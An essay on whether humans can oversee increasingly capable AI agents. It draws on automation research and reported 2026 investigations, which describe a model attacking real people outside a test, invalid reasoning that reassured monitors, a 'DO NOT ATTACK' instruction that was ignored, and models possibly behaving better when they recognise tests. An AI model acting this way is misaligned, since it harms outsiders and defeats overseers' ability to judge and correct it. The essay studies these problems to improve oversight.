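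An agent's explanations can also make failures harder to recognise. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity test during which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

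Mythos 5 often stated that its target, a software project's maintainer, was part of the exercise, but its reasons did not support this. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers keep such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured continuing the attack. A supervisor who skimmed this reasoning could easily have been reassured.

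Asking the agent is not a reliable check either. Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

### Could the supervisor do the task instead?

A driver who takes over from an automated car needs a few seconds and the ability to drive, which most adults in rich countries have. Robot operators' abilities vary more. For example, the operators with spinal cord injuries could not pick up a cup by hand, but they could steer the robot arm to it.

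METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

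Redoing such a task by hand would take a supervisor more than three working days, so even a programmer with the necessary skill may have no practical alternative to the agent's version. Rejecting the work takes less skill than redoing it, but the supervisor then has to do without it or ask an agent to try again.

Time horizons can make agents sound more capable than they are at work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and its human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found the doubling time quite robust but the horizons themselves less so. Plausible errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

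The difference may be even larger on real projects. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

People also remain better than models at some work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A supervisor who can't code as well as an agent may therefore still be the better judge of whether the project is worth doing.

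### Is there a safe state to fall back on?

A cobot can usually stop without hurting anyone, but a car on a motorway has no completely safe state. If the driver doesn't respond, a Level 3 car has to stop, possibly in a live lane.

An agent at a permission prompt can generally wait as long as necessary, and a programmer can often restore an earlier version of the code. Supervisors of agents are better off than drivers in this respect, so most of the research on takeover time does not apply to them.

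But some actions can't be undone. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that restoring a project's files does not recall a message the agent has already sent. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that they examined, 37 clearly described a record of the agent's actions, but only six clearly showed where somebody could intervene before an action took effect, and only two clearly showed how to recover from a wrong one. Some systems may have safeguards that these sources don't describe.

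Stopping an agent does more harm when the capability gap is wider. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave them in a worse state than if it had never started. If nobody on the staff could finish the job, the company may feel it has to let the agent continue.

Telling an agent to stop may also not be enough. In one simulation, Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. People would normally give such an instruction in a message, which the model might follow more reliably. Even so, enforcing a stop from outside the agent, for instance by withdrawing its access, is safer.

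### Does the machine stay the same long enough to learn?

Cars and cobots behave much the same from one day to the next, although software updates change cars and a new tool can change how dangerous a cobot is. The user who controlled a home robot through muscle signals had time to learn that it recognised a "cup with lid" better than a "cup".

Companies replace the models behind agents every few months, and a new model can behave very differently. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and recorded how often each tried to send malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

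| Company | Model | Runs in which it tried |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| | Opus 5 | 1% |
| | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The researchers switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards and designed the scenarios to encourage them to go beyond their tasks, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. They do show that experience with one model can be a poor guide to the next. Someone who had learned that GPT-5.5 stayed within its task would have been wrong to expect the same of GPT-6 Astra.

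Rare failures also give the operator less to learn from. Suppose an operator checks 50 actions a day. If one action in 1,000 fails and the operator recognises 90% of failures, they notice one about every 22 working days. If only one action in 10,000 fails and the operator recognises 30% of failures, they notice one about every 667 working days, or more than two and a half years. At the rate METR reports, time horizons would double about nine times in that period.

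Agents also improve unevenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify an answer. A user who sees an agent's code get better every month has little reason to conclude that its business advice is improving as quickly, and doing so would show what Lee and See call unspecific trust.

### Does the machine behave the same when nobody is watching?

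Drivers and robot operators can normally assume that a machine behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception, because their software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it stays within the limits people intend). Anthropic's more recent models mentioned this much more often and rarely or never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

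Suppose, for illustration, that an agent oversteps its instructions in 1% of tasks when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of tests but only 5% of real tasks, it will overstep in 0.1% of tests and 0.95% of real tasks. A careful supervisor who estimated the failure rate from the tests would put it almost ten times too low, and would overtrust the agent despite having good evidence for that trust.

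Researchers can try to make tests more realistic. Earlier in 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, described test runs that the models they examined could not reliably tell from real use. Making tests this realistic may be harder with newer models. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

A model's mistaken belief that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people while stating that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model states that nothing is real.

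### When checking stops paying

A check is worth its cost when d × p × L > c. A more capable agent lowers p, the chance that an action fails. If its failures are harder to recognise, d, the chance that a check catches a failure, also falls. But people give it more important work, which raises L, the loss from an uncaught failure. The table shows how these changes could affect an operator whose checks cost $5 each.

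| Situation | p | d | L | Average loss without checks | Average saved by a check | Cheaper choice, with total cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | $10,000 | $10 | $9 | Check: $6 |
| More capable agent with more important work | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | $100,000 | $10 | $3 | Don't check: $10 |
| The same, with failures made easier to recognise | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | $100,000 | $10 | $8 | Check: $7 |
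| The same, with limits on the damage instead | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | $10,000 | $1 | $0.30 | Don't check: $1 |

The more capable agent fails a tenth as often, but the operator's cost per action rises from $6 to $10. The operator is right to stop checking, because each check would cost $5 and save $3. An operator who knows these numbers isn't overtrusting the agent or being complacent, so correcting their trust would not help.

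Checks may also become more expensive, because reviewing 27 hours' worth of work takes longer than reading one command. If each check cost $12, checking would lose money even if the operator recognised every failure, because there would be only $10 to save.

The result depends on L growing as fast as p falls. If the more capable agent did the same work as before, the average loss without checks would be $1, and the operator would be better off. The average loss also doesn't reflect the risk of ruin. A small business that could not survive losing $100,000 might sensibly pay $5 to cut that risk by 30%.

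Failures may not become rare, because people give better agents harder tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. A user who always works near that limit will see many failures and so have reason to keep checking. Overtrust is a greater danger in long routine jobs that the agent almost always gets right.

### Work that is easier to check than to do

A supervisor can be less capable than the machine if checking the work is much easier than doing it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, and at ten seconds a line, a person would have needed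 about 24 years of full-time work to read it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A person who could never have found the proof can rely on it if they trust the checking program and confirm that the theorem it checked is the Riemann hypothesis. Confirming that takes some mathematical skill, but far less than finding the proof.

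Few of the jobs people give to agents come with such an exact statement of what counts as correct. A computer could prove that a billing program meets its specification, but if the specification did not mention refunds, a program that ignored them could pass. The supervisor would still have to think of refunds. That is easier than finding the mistake in the code, and it depends on knowing the business, which the supervisor may understand better than the agent.

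Epoch AI's finding strengthens this reply. If models are improving fastest where software can verify the answer, the gap may become widest where supervisors can most easily get help. But verification in programming often means running tests, which are much weaker than a proof. In the programming experiment, all the code with silent defects had passed its tests.

### AI reviewers

Where no proof is possible, another AI system can do the checking. Anthropic's automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than its testers did. An AI reviewer can also examine far more than people can. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million records for signs that a model had reached the internet. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, which would have taken one person working full-time about 77 years at one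 minute per record.

The same investigation shows why somebody has to check the reviewer. An earlier search, also by an AI agent, missed a set of records, and one of them contained a fourth incident of a model gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic found those records only while preparing material for METR. The wider search then found the same four incidents and no others as serious, but an outsider can't easily tell how many Claude might have overlooked.

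A second reviewer helps only if it catches failures that the first one misses. If two reviewers each catch 89% of failures and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 98.8%. Anthropic's testers blocked so few of the commands missed by the company's automated check that they would have added almost nothing to it. Two models from the same company, with similar training, may well miss the same failures.

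A reviewer can also believe a bad explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify that behaviour. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the automated check in Claude Code.

AI reviewers therefore raise d but give the supervisor another machine to trust. That may still be worthwhile, because a company can measure a reviewer more easily than it can check every action. It can plant 1,000 known faults, count how many the reviewer catches and repeat the test whenever the model changes. The result is useful only if the planted faults resemble real ones, and people can't plant kinds of fault they wouldn't recognise.

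### Cars that no longer rely on a driver

A sufficiently reliable machine may not need a supervisor. Lift passengers don't watch the controls, and watching would do little to help them. Google came to a similar conclusion about cars after testing a system that drove itself on motorways but needed a person ready to take over.

In 2012 and 2013, Google let employees from outside its self-driving project use the system on their commutes. They had promised to pay attention and knew cameras were recording them. One turned round to look for a laptop on the back seat while the car was travelling at about 65 mph. John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, told reporters in 2017 that others had napped or put on make-up. Google stopped developing the system and began working on cars that would never need the passenger to drive.

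Waymo has since published evidence that its cars can do without a supervising driver. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study, compared the cars with human drivers in the four American cities where Waymo operated. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers worked for Waymo, and serious crashes are so rare that few happen even in 56.7 million miles. One of the researchers, Trent Victor, had earlier led the Volvo test-track study in which drivers watched their cars hit an object.

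Waymo's driverless cars still have some human support. Staff can respond when a car requests guidance in an unclear situation, but the car doesn't depend on them to avoid a collision and has to reach a safe stop by itself. It drives only in areas where the company has prepared it to.

An AI agent without a human fallback would need similar limits. Its developer would have to restrict it to a defined kind of work with defined tools, and it would have to be able to stop on its own and undo its mistakes without help. An agent that corrects spelling in documents might already qualify if every earlier version is kept, but one that pays invoices and emails suppliers would not, because it could not take back a payment or an email.

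The developer would also need to count the agent's actions and failures, and compare its failure rate with that of skilled people doing the same work. Failures are harder to count for agents than for cars, because an agent's failure is easier to miss than a serious crash. Suppose evaluators watched three million actions and noticed no failures. If they could recognise every failure, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million. If they could recognise only three in ten, they could be equally confident only that it was below one in 300,000. The developer would therefore still need somebody who can recognise failures, even after removing the supervisor.

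Anthropic has partly done this by making an automated check the default instead of manual approval. Its experiment is good evidence that the check catches more dangerous commands than bored testers do. It does not show how often an agent with the check causes serious harm, which is the kind of figure Waymo published for its cars.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite of Google's choice. They argue in an August 2026 paper that people need to oversee agents, but that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent tires from approving one request after another, and also gets less practice at doing the work and judging it critically. They become less able to intervene just as the agent takes on more.

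Training could make overtrust worse. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's reactions. If a tired supervisor approves whatever is easy to skim, and developers count the approval as a success, the model may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next supervisor even less careful. An agent that could predict which parts of its work nobody inspects might also learn to leave its failures there.

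Their proposed remedies include having supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, do some work without AI, and take breaks from overseeing. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether supervisors notice. This works even if the agent can recognise tests, because a person can insert the errors after the agent has finished. They admit that monitoring supervisors this way is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse it.

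They reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They write that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a long plan. They also doubt that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, partly because training on people's preferences relies on the same weakened judgement.

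The claim that oversight itself does the damage goes beyond the evidence. Much of the research Mitchell and colleagues cite, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot, concerns people who use AI rather than people who oversee it. The fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate has other possible explanations. Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop potential and report no case in which anyone has measured it.

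Some results with agents suggest the opposite. In the experiment with silent defects, programmers did better after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out, and people experienced with agents did no worse than others. People may get better at overseeing agents with practice if they learn what they missed. Users who approve prompts all day rarely learn this, so Mitchell and colleagues may be right about how most people oversee agents now.

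The capability gap is a more serious problem for their proposals. Breaks and unaided practice can preserve a programmer's ability to recognise mistakes, but can't create it. If an agent's work is beyond anyone on the staff, even a rested and well-practised supervisor will miss most of its subtle failures. The proposals that depend least on the supervisor's skill, such as limiting what an agent may do without approval and having software check what it can, should remain more effective.

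### What carries over to more capable agents

| Finding from robots, cars and automation | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People side with a machine they think is the better judge | Yes | A wider gap gives them more reason to, even when the machine is wrong |
| People ignore alerts that are mostly false | Yes | This needs only many harmless alerts, whatever the machine's ability |
| Physical limits protect people who aren't paying attention | Yes | Restricted permissions do the same, provided that the agent can't get round them |
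| People check a reliable machine less | With changes | Not checking may be sensible if the supervisor would not recognise a failure |
| People recover better if they keep making some of the decisions | With changes | They may have to decide on goals and limits instead of individual steps |
| Displays of the machine's confidence help people step in | With changes | They help only if the machine can tell when it is likely to be wrong |
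| Experience of failures makes people more watchful | With changes | The failures have to be recognisable, and people need new examples when the model changes |
| Practice keeps people able to take over | With changes | It helps where people had the skill to begin with, but redoing the work may take days |
| Drivers need several seconds to take back control | No, for an agent waiting at a prompt | The agent can wait, though an agent running without prompts may act before anyone can stop it |
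| Reminders to look help people notice danger | No, where looking does not reveal the failure | The supervisor needs a proof, a better test or another reviewer |
| A machine's record in tests predicts how it will behave in use | No, if the machine can recognise tests | It may behave better in a test than at work |
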